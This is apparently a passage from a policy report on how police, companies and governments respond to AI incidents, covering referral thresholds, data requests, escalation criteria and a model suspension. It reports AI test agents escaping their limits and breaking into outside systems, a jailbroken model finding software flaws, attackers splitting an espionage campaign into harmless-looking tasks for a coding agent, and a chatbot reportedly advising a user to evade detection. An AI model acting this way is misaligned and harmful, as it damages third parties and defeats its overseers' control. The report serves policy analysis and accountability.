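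After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that she had a second account, which its checks for returning users had missed, and reported it to the police. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT, on the second account, had advised her to avoid detection by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. A lower reporting threshold could have brought the first account to police attention, but it would not have helped with an account that OpenAI had not connected to her.

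### How low to set the threshold

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company treats a threat as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure as it stood in April:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or account.
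2. A trained reviewer reads it in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. For the more serious cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. This does not show how many other people OpenAI would refer, because almost any company would now refer an account it knows belonged to a murderer.

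A hypothetical example shows why this number matters. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, and ten of the users will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 50 accounts to the police, including three of the ten attackers. Under a looser rule, they refer 1,000 accounts, including eight attackers. The looser rule identifies five more attackers, but reviewers also refer 992 harmless people instead of 47. About one in 17 referrals is an attacker under the strict rule, compared with one in 125 under the looser one.

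Some of those 992 people would be writing crime novels, and others would be in distress and might stop asking for help if they expected a police visit. Al-Sibai describes how users reacted angrily in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it might report threats. OpenAI has also been criticised for failing to report a user.

When a warning is weak, the police can also check whether the person owns guns or has worried neighbours before, which OpenAI cannot do, and use this to decide whether to visit. This is a good reason to refer some cases that fall short of imminent danger, provided the police have people to assess them. A referral could begin with only the relevant extract and enough information to identify the user, which would protect more of the user's privacy than handing over months of conversations.

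### What the Canadian authorities did

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa in February and met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in March. OpenAI is now in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre. Solomon also said OpenAI would check earlier flagged cases against its new criteria, but the company did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). His office said in September that OpenAI had undertaken such a review. There is no public figure for how many users it then referred.

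The Canadian AI Safety Institute gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols in April, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Its review was still open in September. Giving a technical body this access is sensible because it can examine how OpenAI's detection works without revealing to the public, or to potential attackers, how to get round it.

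None of this created a legal duty to warn the police. British Columbia's premier called for a national threshold for such warnings. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that restricting access to chatbots would not solve the problem, because it would not set out what companies should do when they detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age. The attacker was 18 at the time of the shooting, so a ban on chatbots for children would not have applied to her then.

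The federal government has responded with Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in September. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP that someone may kill or seriously harm another person, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Chatbots would also have to interrupt a conversation in which a user expresses an intention to hurt someone and direct the user to human help. Companies would have to publish safety plans that describe their procedures for notifying the police (BLG, 2026).

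Neilson, in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, expects companies to protect themselves by being overcautious at their users' expense. He works for a civil liberties group that is campaigning against the bill, but the risk is real if the only penalty is for reporting too little. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, also opposes a duty to report every disturbing conversation, because it would overwhelm the police. He objects to the present arrangement because nobody outside the company can check the threshold for reporting. Companies could partly address this objection by publishing how many users they refer to the police and how many of those referrals the police found useful.

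### How police get the user's data

A referral gives the police a lead, but they usually have to ask for more information. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) sets out what the company requires from them. The table also includes figures from OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026.

| Type of request | What police can obtain | What OpenAI requires in the US | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
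|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | Name, e-mail address, payments | Subpoena, court order or warrant | 224 received, data disclosed in 146 | 620 received |
| Content | Prompts, answers and files | Warrant or equivalent | 75 received, data disclosed in 62 | 146 received |
| Emergency | Data needed to prevent the harm | Good-faith belief in a danger of death or serious injury | 10 received, data disclosed in 1 | 28 received |

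Police made ten emergency requests to OpenAI for data in late 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. An officer making such a request has to explain what the emergency is, why there is no time for a court order, and how the data would help. OpenAI does not say why it disclosed nothing in the other nine cases, and some of those requests may have been weak. The figures cover only requests from governments, and OpenAI does not publish a matching count of the users it refers to the police on its own initiative.

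The police also have to identify the account they are asking about. This is easy after a referral but harder when the victim does not know whose model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, the police would have had to start with the service that stored the attacker's files, get the details of whoever opened that account, and work back from there. They might have needed a separate court order for each company.

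Records may disappear while the police are still gathering the evidence for a warrant. If the police ask, OpenAI's US company will preserve a user's data for 90 days and then for another 90, so they should ask on the first day. OpenAI normally tells users before it hands over their data, so investigators who need secrecy may also have to get a court order forbidding it to notify the user.

### When the evidence is in another country

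OpenAI's US company will answer some foreign orders directly if they are valid in the country that issued them and consistent with US law. In other cases, police must use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to obtain evidence through the second country's courts. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland come under OpenAI's Irish company, so a German or French officer would often have to send a request to Ireland.

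A treaty request can take longer than the 180 days that OpenAI agrees to preserve the data. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty whose members include Canada and the United States, partly addresses this. Each member keeps a 24-hour contact point that police can use to have data in another country preserved quickly while the slower request for disclosure goes ahead.

International police bodies mostly help national forces find and talk to each other. Interpol carries messages and alerts between its member countries, and Europol also analyses evidence and coordinates operations for EU members and their partners. Neither has officers who make arrests. The FBI can investigate and arrest suspects in the United States, but abroad it depends on local police. An investigator in Europe who traced an agent to an American developer would probably need the FBI or the US Department of Justice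 to obtain the developer's internal e-mails, since OpenAI's policy for police, for example, covers data about users.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, police had more success obtaining data than other authorities did. The RCMP said that every company that received a request for data had complied. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* that OpenAI refused to show the conversations to provincial officials. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to the Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Police have strong powers when there is a crime to investigate, but because the attacker is dead, the evidence the RCMP has collected may never become public through a criminal trial.

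### Stopping the attack without destroying the evidence

A company under attack wants to shut the intruder out immediately, while the police want to identify the intruder. Closing an account or wiping a machine can remove the best way to do that. Watching the intruder for longer may reveal more accounts and victims, but it also allows more damage.

AI agents make waiting riskier. Hugging Face's log of the July intrusion shows an average of roughly 280 actions an hour over two and a half days. If the agents had still been connected while responders spent an hour copying disks, they would have had time for hundreds more actions.

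Responders can avoid most of the conflict by doing things in the right order. They can first disconnect a machine from the network but leave it running, because switching it off erases its memory. They can then copy the memory and disk, record who made the copies and when, and only afterwards rebuild the machine. Hugging Face has not said whether it copied the disks before rebuilding its machines.

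This doesn't work as well for evidence on other people's systems. Hugging Face had no power to preserve the short-lived environments the agents worked from. The police could have asked the hosting companies to preserve them, but that would have helped only if the companies still had something to keep. This is a strong reason to call the police in the first hours of an attack, even before anyone knows whether they will open a case.

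### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the clearest public account of a person misusing a model. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

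The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They split the intrusion into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using a stolen password or removing data.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers could therefore notice the first bans while Anthropic was still looking for other accounts. Anthropic evidently accepted this risk to limit the damage, which was reasonable because intrusions were under way at several organisations.

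Anthropic published its report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign. The report does not name the authorities Anthropic contacted or give the date it warned each victim, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FBI was involved or whether a victim heard on the first day or the tenth.

Security researchers criticised the report for containing no indicators, which also meant nobody outside Anthropic could check its description of the campaign. This mattered more because some early claims needed correcting. A day after publication, Anthropic changed "thousands of requests per second" in its summary to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

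Anthropic may have had reasons to leave the indicators out. The attackers mostly used common, freely available tools, so a list of their software would have matched many legitimate security tests. Anthropic also says it notified industry partners, who may have received more detail in private. But the attackers must have used network addresses to connect and to receive the stolen data. After two months and a round of bans, Anthropic could probably have published at least some of the old addresses without harming an investigation.

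No arrests are publicly known. Foreign police cannot arrest suspects in China unless the Chinese authorities cooperate, which is unlikely if the state sponsored the suspects. US prosecutors have charged Chinese state hackers in earlier cases but usually could not bring them to court. Anthropic's warnings to victims were therefore probably more useful than any criminal case would be, and the company could send them without waiting for the police.

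### When there may be no criminal

Hugging Face was right to report the July break-in to the police, even though it turned out to come from an OpenAI test. But most computer-crime laws require intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended to break into Hugging Face.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but the person must still have accessed the computer intentionally. The basic hacking offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

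An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it, even if its written reasoning clearly describes a plan to break in. Under US law a company can be guilty of a crime that its employee commits at work, but prosecutors usually have to find an employee who had the necessary intent. Evidence of what OpenAI's staff understood about the agents when the tests resumed on 7 July would therefore be more useful to the police than the agent transcripts that METR and Redwood examined. Even if staff knew that another escape was possible, being careless about that risk is not the same as intending an intrusion.

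On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government sought advice on whether the intrusion was an offence and whether to refer it to the federal police. The answer is not yet public, and any police investigation would start with evidence that is months old.

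As far as is publicly known, nobody faces criminal charges over the Hugging Face intrusion either. The legal action so far has come through other routes:

- Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls broke consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
- A civil suit asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and argues that the company is responsible for what they do. OpenAI says it has no merit, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports.
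- California has brought its own civil suit, which accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings and misleading the public. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of an NBC News report, adds an allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public.

Civil cases suit these facts better, because a court can find a company negligent without finding that anyone intended harm. If California's figures are right, its investigation has also uncovered more than OpenAI voluntarily disclosed.

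Criminal law is more useful when someone dies. Sharma has asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code to provide a clearer way to hold people and companies accountable for the actions of AI. The code already covers criminal negligence by organisations, and Sharma says the existing principles do not exempt AI. The difficulty in the Tumbler Ridge case is that failing to act is normally criminal negligence only if there was a legal duty to act, and Canada has no clear duty to report a dangerous user. A law creating such a duty might therefore do more to clarify criminal liability than a new offence written for AI.

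Lawmakers could address break-ins by agents by making it a crime to recklessly keep running an agent after learning that it has escaped its limits. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes similar incidents at Meta and Google, which suggest that the situation will recur. But the threat of prosecution would give staff another reason not to record or share what they had seen, so any such offence should be narrow and should count a prompt warning to the victim in the developer's favour.

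### Operation Cumberland

Police cooperation works best when everyone agrees that there is a crime and someone has a list of suspects. In Operation Cumberland, Danish police led forces from 19 countries against people who shared AI-generated sexual images of children. The main suspect, a Danish man arrested in November 2024, had run a website that customers paid a small sum to access.

Europol's cybercrime centre helped coordinate the investigation and analyse the evidence, according to the Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce's *Operation Cumberland* (2025). National police forces then acted on the information about suspects in their own countries. A cybercrime unit in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, identified and arrested a man after receiving information from Europol, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*.

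By the end of February 2025 the police had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 of them (about 9%), searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices. Most of the arrests took place on 26 February, according to LBC's *25 arrested as part of global crackdown on AI-generated child sex abuse*. Making arrests on the same day gives suspects less chance to warn each other or delete files. The operation was still running, so these figures were not final.

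Differences between national laws still hindered police. *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Riehle, 2025) points out that countries often had no law on wholly artificial images. If what a suspect did is legal in a country, police there may be unable to search the suspect's home, whether for their own investigation or to help another country. An intrusion by an autonomous agent could raise the same problem if one country criminalised recklessness and another required intent.

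### The CyberTipline and the cost of too many reports

The CyberTipline, which handles reports of child sexual exploitation, is the most developed standing channel between technology companies and the police. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs it. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. NCMEC reviews each report and sends it to the appropriate police force, so companies do not have to work out which force to contact.

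According to OpenAI, a report may include the illegal file and information about the user and the child. This gives the police much more to work with than a worrying conversation does. Possessing the file is usually a crime in itself, and software can recognise copies of known images. A reviewer reading a violent conversation has to judge what the user will do next, and often no crime has taken place yet.

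OpenAI sent the CyberTipline 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. If someone at NCMEC or a police force spent ten minutes on each, one company's reports would occupy about 15 people seven days a week before any investigation began.

The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of offenders. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, including follow-ups when it learns more. Reports can also increase because a company has improved its detection or changed its criteria. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, warned after Operation Cumberland that the growing volume of AI-made images makes it harder to identify offenders and victims. Officers may spend days looking for a child who does not exist, which delays their work on cases involving real children.

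Companies can make their reports more useful by combining those about the same user, marking images they believe are AI-generated and having a person look at each file before sending it. The last step also matters legally, because in 2021 a federal appeals court covering the western United States held that police needed a warrant to open reported files that nobody at the company had viewed. An automatic report may take the company almost no work, but an officer may then need a warrant to look at the evidence.

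A similar hub for threats of violence would save AI companies from finding the right police force in every country, and it could match reports from two companies about the same person. It would need a higher threshold than the CyberTipline, because violent talk is common and seldom leads to an attack. It would also need staff who could assess a threat within hours, or the police might not read a timely warning until after the attack.

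## Who decides that an incident needs a national or international response

The organisations involved can handle most AI incidents themselves, perhaps with help from a regulator or the police. The hospital's leaked file is one example. But if agents running on the same model began leaking files from hundreds of hospitals in several countries, no single regulator or police force could cope, and somebody would have to decide that the incident needed a national or international response. This decision is called escalation.

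### The steps of an escalation

Officials first assess whether the incident is severe enough to cross a threshold. If it is, they name a lead, bring the necessary people together and act. Later they decide when the emergency is over, which is called standing down.

The 2016 American scheme for cyber attacks covers all of these steps. Officials rate an incident from 0 to 5. An incident at level 3 or above is likely to affect something like public safety, national security or the economy, and federal agencies form a joint coordination group to respond to it. Each part of the response has a lead agency chosen in advance. The group dissolves when ordinary procedures are enough again.

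The scheme was written for attacks on computers. It gives no guidance on a model that helps someone make a weapon, or on a developer that can't stop its own agents.

### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, set out a test for deciding when an AI incident needs help from other countries. They considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight. An assessor works through the eight in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate", which means mobilising an international response; "alert", which means giving other countries information or support; or no action.

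| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, no action |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | No field is excluded |
| 3 | Does an immediate trigger apply? | Escalate at once |
| 4 | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | Assess them together |
| 5 | Is the harm in a recognised category, and at level 4 or 5 of a five-level scale? | Escalate |
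| 6 | Has the harm crossed borders, or does stopping it require action abroad? | Escalate, or in milder cases alert |
| 7 | Will permanent damage have consequences in other countries? | Escalate |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | Alert; otherwise no action |

The third criterion is met when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone steals the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained, or when a developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. None of these requires proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues argue that in such cases there is little time to act, and that whoever detects the danger usually can't tell what damage it is causing. For example, a developer knows that its weights have been stolen but not what the thief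 does with them. Similarly, a country must tell the World Health Organization about any case of smallpox without first judging how serious it is.

Under the fourth criterion, incidents count as related if they share a technical component, such as a model, and occur within about 30 days of each other. The limit is 60 days for similar uses of AI and 90 days for similar behaviour by different models.

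For the seventh, the assessor estimates the share of the damage that nobody can reverse, from 0 to 1, starting with the worst value the evidence allows. If the hospital does not know whether its supplier has copied the patient records, the value is 1. The value falls towards 0 if the supplier can show that it deleted the only copy before anyone read it.

### What the ten test incidents showed

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as no action.

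| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Spread across borders, with deaths |
| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | A pattern of linked incidents across borders |
| Russian propaganda planted for AI models to train on | Escalate | Spread across borders and hard to reverse |
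| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Could become severe if repeated widely |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | No action | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | No action | Military |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | No action | AI not treated as a cause |

The criteria worked best on single, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. The near-miss criterion also worked well. It covered the exposed database, which did little actual harm because researchers reported it before any known misuse.

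The immediate triggers did not determine the outcome of any of the ten cases. They applied only in an invented version of the ricin plot in which a model had helped to make the poison. There is therefore little real evidence for the triggers, which are the most distinctive part of the design.

The severity scale handled psychological harm badly. Its upper levels describe tangible damage, so distress and humiliation don't fit well anywhere on it. It also gives a sexualised image of a child the same score as one of an adult. Gomez and colleagues report the results inconsistently. In one passage the Grok incident meets the severity criterion, but in another it reaches only level 3 and escalates because it crossed borders. They also list no excluded fields but discard the military case as out of scope. The designers had plenty of time and still applied the test inconsistently, so officials in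 a hurry would probably disagree more.

Some harm has no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because ChatGPT is used almost everywhere, this harm would always meet the cross-border criterion and trigger a constant alarm. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses rise well above it. Developers would first have to measure the same things in the same way.

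The other large gap is in data. A single developer can find incidents that involve its own model, but it can't see the same behaviour in a competitor's. Sharing data between developers would help, though not with the Russian campaign. Three of the four incidents in that campaign left no useful sign in any developer's systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors made the connection.

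### The criteria applied to the Hugging Face incident

The paper came out three months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the intrusion is a fair test of its criteria. The table applies them as of 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents controlled its package server, and as of 20 July, when the two companies connected their investigations.

| Criterion | 5 July | 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause | Yes | Yes |
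| 2. In scope | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Arguable: agents had escaped, but OpenAI could still stop the test | Arguable, for the same reason |
| 4. Pattern | Yes, with the alert of 27 June | Yes, with the events of 27 June and 5 July |
| 5. Severe harm | No, only OpenAI's own server affected | Probably not: stolen credentials and several days of repairs |
| 6. Across borders | No | Unclear: depends on where the other affected services were |
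| 7. Permanent damage abroad | No | No clear evidence |
| 8. Near miss relevant to others | Probably | Yes |
| Result | Probably an alert | An alert, or escalation under criterion 3 or 6 |

The third criterion is the hardest to apply because Gomez and colleagues word it in two ways. Their summary describes a system that has "evaded the control" of its developer, which fits agents that broke out of a test. Their detailed question is whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time if it had known what the agents were doing. The detailed question should also cover whether the developer knows where its agents are, since the power to stop them is of little use without that knowledge.

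The eighth criterion is uncertain too. On 5 July an assessor would have had to imagine damage at level 4 or 5, and the intrusion that followed was probably milder. But an alert that day would have reached other developers six days before the agents reached Hugging Face. Only OpenAI had the information to send one, but the leaders responsible did not understand what the agents had been doing, and a good threshold would not have changed that.

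### How the US government suspended Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US government made its own escalation decision and restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while only selected partners could use Mythos.

The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Officials and Anthropic held their first calls on Friday 12 June, and accounts of them conflict. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's attitude, and a source who said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave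 no details on the first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

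The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the letter probably relied on a 2018 export-control law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about sales of chip technology to China, but it had not previously applied one to every foreigner in the world.

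Very few people could check the evidence. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the finding was minor because several weaker models, including other companies', could find the same flaws. These accounts can't both be right if they describe the same finding. Outsiders didn't have access to Amazon's report, and for 18 days they didn't have access to the model either.

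CAISI was best placed to judge the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and CAISI was not neutral either, because it belongs to the department that issued the order. Still, the government had good reason to publish stronger evidence if it had any. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argued that the government should have released some of what it knew.

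The government eased the restrictions on 26 June, when it let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks in the models and tell the government about malicious activity, according to the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

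The Commerce Department led the government's response and acted within three days of the release. It had no published threshold for acting and did not say at the start what would end the restrictions. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, former Commerce official Christopher Padilla called this kind of policymaking ad hoc and transactional. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

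The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the finding was, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. A short pause while CAISI checked the finding would have been defensible, but blocking hundreds of millions of people for 18 days is hard to justify without a published reason.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the next emergency, in July, because they restrict who may access a technology and the danger came from a test inside OpenAI. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government had already asked OpenAI to limit its first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That restriction applied to customers, so it did not stop OpenAI's own agents.

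### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first two, since it unlocked one behaviour that weaker models already had. It would also have scored low on the fourth while only a few people knew of it. By the officials' account, it would have scored high on the first two. With a shared scale, both sides would have seen what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to run the test, because a developer should not score a jailbreak of its own model.

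### The White House Accord and the task force

The executive order of 2 June was meant to make some of these arguments happen before a release. It encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Anthropic released Fable a week after the president signed the order.

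On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Accord recommends four layers of controls and outside auditors, and commits the companies to regular meetings on good practice. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord was a change for an administration that had been suspicious of outside safety testers.

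The government's AI task force met six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December and agreed dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates.

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models entering systems in unexpected ways |
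| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for these controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and an auditor might have asked why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. But none of these dates concerns an emergency or settles who would declare one, who could order a test to stop, or whether an auditor would have to report an alarming finding to anyone outside the company.

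Geller reported that CISA appears to be absent from the task force, which makes this worse because the 2016 scheme puts CISA in charge of protecting victims in a major cyber attack. If AI agents broke into several hospitals, CISA and the task force might each reasonably expect to lead. The White House could settle this with a short public order naming one of them to lead.

### Britain, the European Union and China

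Britain has a simpler chain of command. One government department leads on each kind of emergency, and ministers meet in COBR, a Cabinet Office committee, for the most serious ones. The NCSC sorts cyber incidents into six categories, the highest of which is a national emergency. The weak point is deciding which department should lead on an AI incident. The technology department oversees the AI Security Institute, but the health department would normally lead if the incident disrupted hospitals. Britain also appears to have no specific legal power to make a developer withdraw a model.

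The Commission has had that power over general-purpose models in the EU since August, through its AI Office. For large cyber incidents, the EU has separate networks, one for technical teams and another, EU-CyCLONe, for the officials who manage national crises. Governments take political decisions together in the Council. These networks were not built around the AI Office. National governments remain responsible for their own security, so although the Commission could withdraw a model, it could not run a country's response.

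Nobody collects the figures needed to rank countries by their readiness for AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues point to public health as a model. Each year 196 countries report on 15 capacities for dealing with disease outbreaks, using 35 indicators. A similar report on AI would at least show which governments have a contact for incidents.

The United States and China have no publicly known working channel for AI incidents. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step created a contact point for an escaped agent or a stolen model. A telephone line would not be enough, because either side can refuse a call. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

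The first message between them could be as simple as a server address and a request to preserve its records. Technical teams could exchange such messages without either government admitting fault. The institutes' international network can't carry them because it does not include China.

### What exercises have shown

CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do. More than 50 specialists from government and industry took part. In a second exercise, at the AI company Scale AI in September, participants talked through an attack on AI in the financial sector.

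CISA used both exercises to write its playbook on sharing information. But the exercises don't show how well the participants would respond to a real incident, and CISA has published no figures on how long people took to find the right contact or which decisions they got wrong.

The Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI governance organised by The Future Society, concluded that response capacity exists "on paper only". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, made by people who work on the subject, some of whom want governments to do more. The Future Society also worked on the escalation criteria, so this conclusion and those criteria are not independent. But the events of 2026 largely support the conclusion. In June the government had a new executive order and still settled the Fable case through hurried calls and a private letter.

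A more useful exercise would give each participant only the information it would have in a real incident. One could have OpenAI's alert of 27 June, another Hugging Face's logs, and a third an unexplained call from the police. The organisers would time how long the participants took to realise they had the same problem, then repeat the exercise with the lead person away. Publishing the times would let others judge whether the next exercise went better.

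### Crisis arrangements agreed in advance

Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, proposes that governments agree in advance how they would handle an AI crisis. A useful agreement would have to settle who calls whom, what evidence they may share and what each country would do first.

The Fable case is a good argument for coordinating with allies beforehand. The American order covered every foreign national, so people abroad lost access to the model overnight, including any who were using it to defend computer systems. Giving allies advance notice would have taken little effort, and an agreed list of exceptions could have let defenders keep working.

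The main objection is that governments break such agreements when they matter most. The Commerce Department did not formally consult other American agencies before acting, so it seems unlikely to have waited for Britain or the EU. A detailed plan can also go out of date within months, and countries may spend years arguing over what counts as a crisis. For these reasons, countries should start small. They could exchange the names of duty officers and promise to warn each other within a day, while leaving each free to decide what to do. Even that would exclude China at first, unless somebody made a separate arrangement.

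### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed an early-warning system for dangerous abilities in AI models, based on the way people report software flaws. Someone who discovers such an ability, such as a developer or an outside tester, sends evidence to a coordinator, who checks which reports matter and passes them to the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. If a new model turned out to be good at attacking hospital equipment, the makers of that equipment could start work on protecting it before the model was widely available.

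In the Fable case, Amazon was the finder and Anthropic the defender, but no coordinator was responsible for checking Amazon's report before officials acted on it. A coordinator could have run the same test on weaker models in a day or two and told both sides the result. Gold Eagle does comparable work for software flaws, but not for model capabilities.

Most objections to the system concern the coordinator. Thieves and the government's own intelligence agencies would both want the coordinator's files, as with Gold Eagle's store of unfixed flaws. CAISI is the natural choice for the role in the United States, but it has no permanent leader. Companies could also use reports to delay a competitor's release.

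Under voluntary reporting, developers also have a reason to withhold findings about their own models. Amazon had little to lose by reporting Fable, but a developer that reports a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model risks having the government block the model, as Anthropic's experience showed. Developers will be more willing to report if they know in advance which findings could lead to a suspension and what they would have to do to end it.
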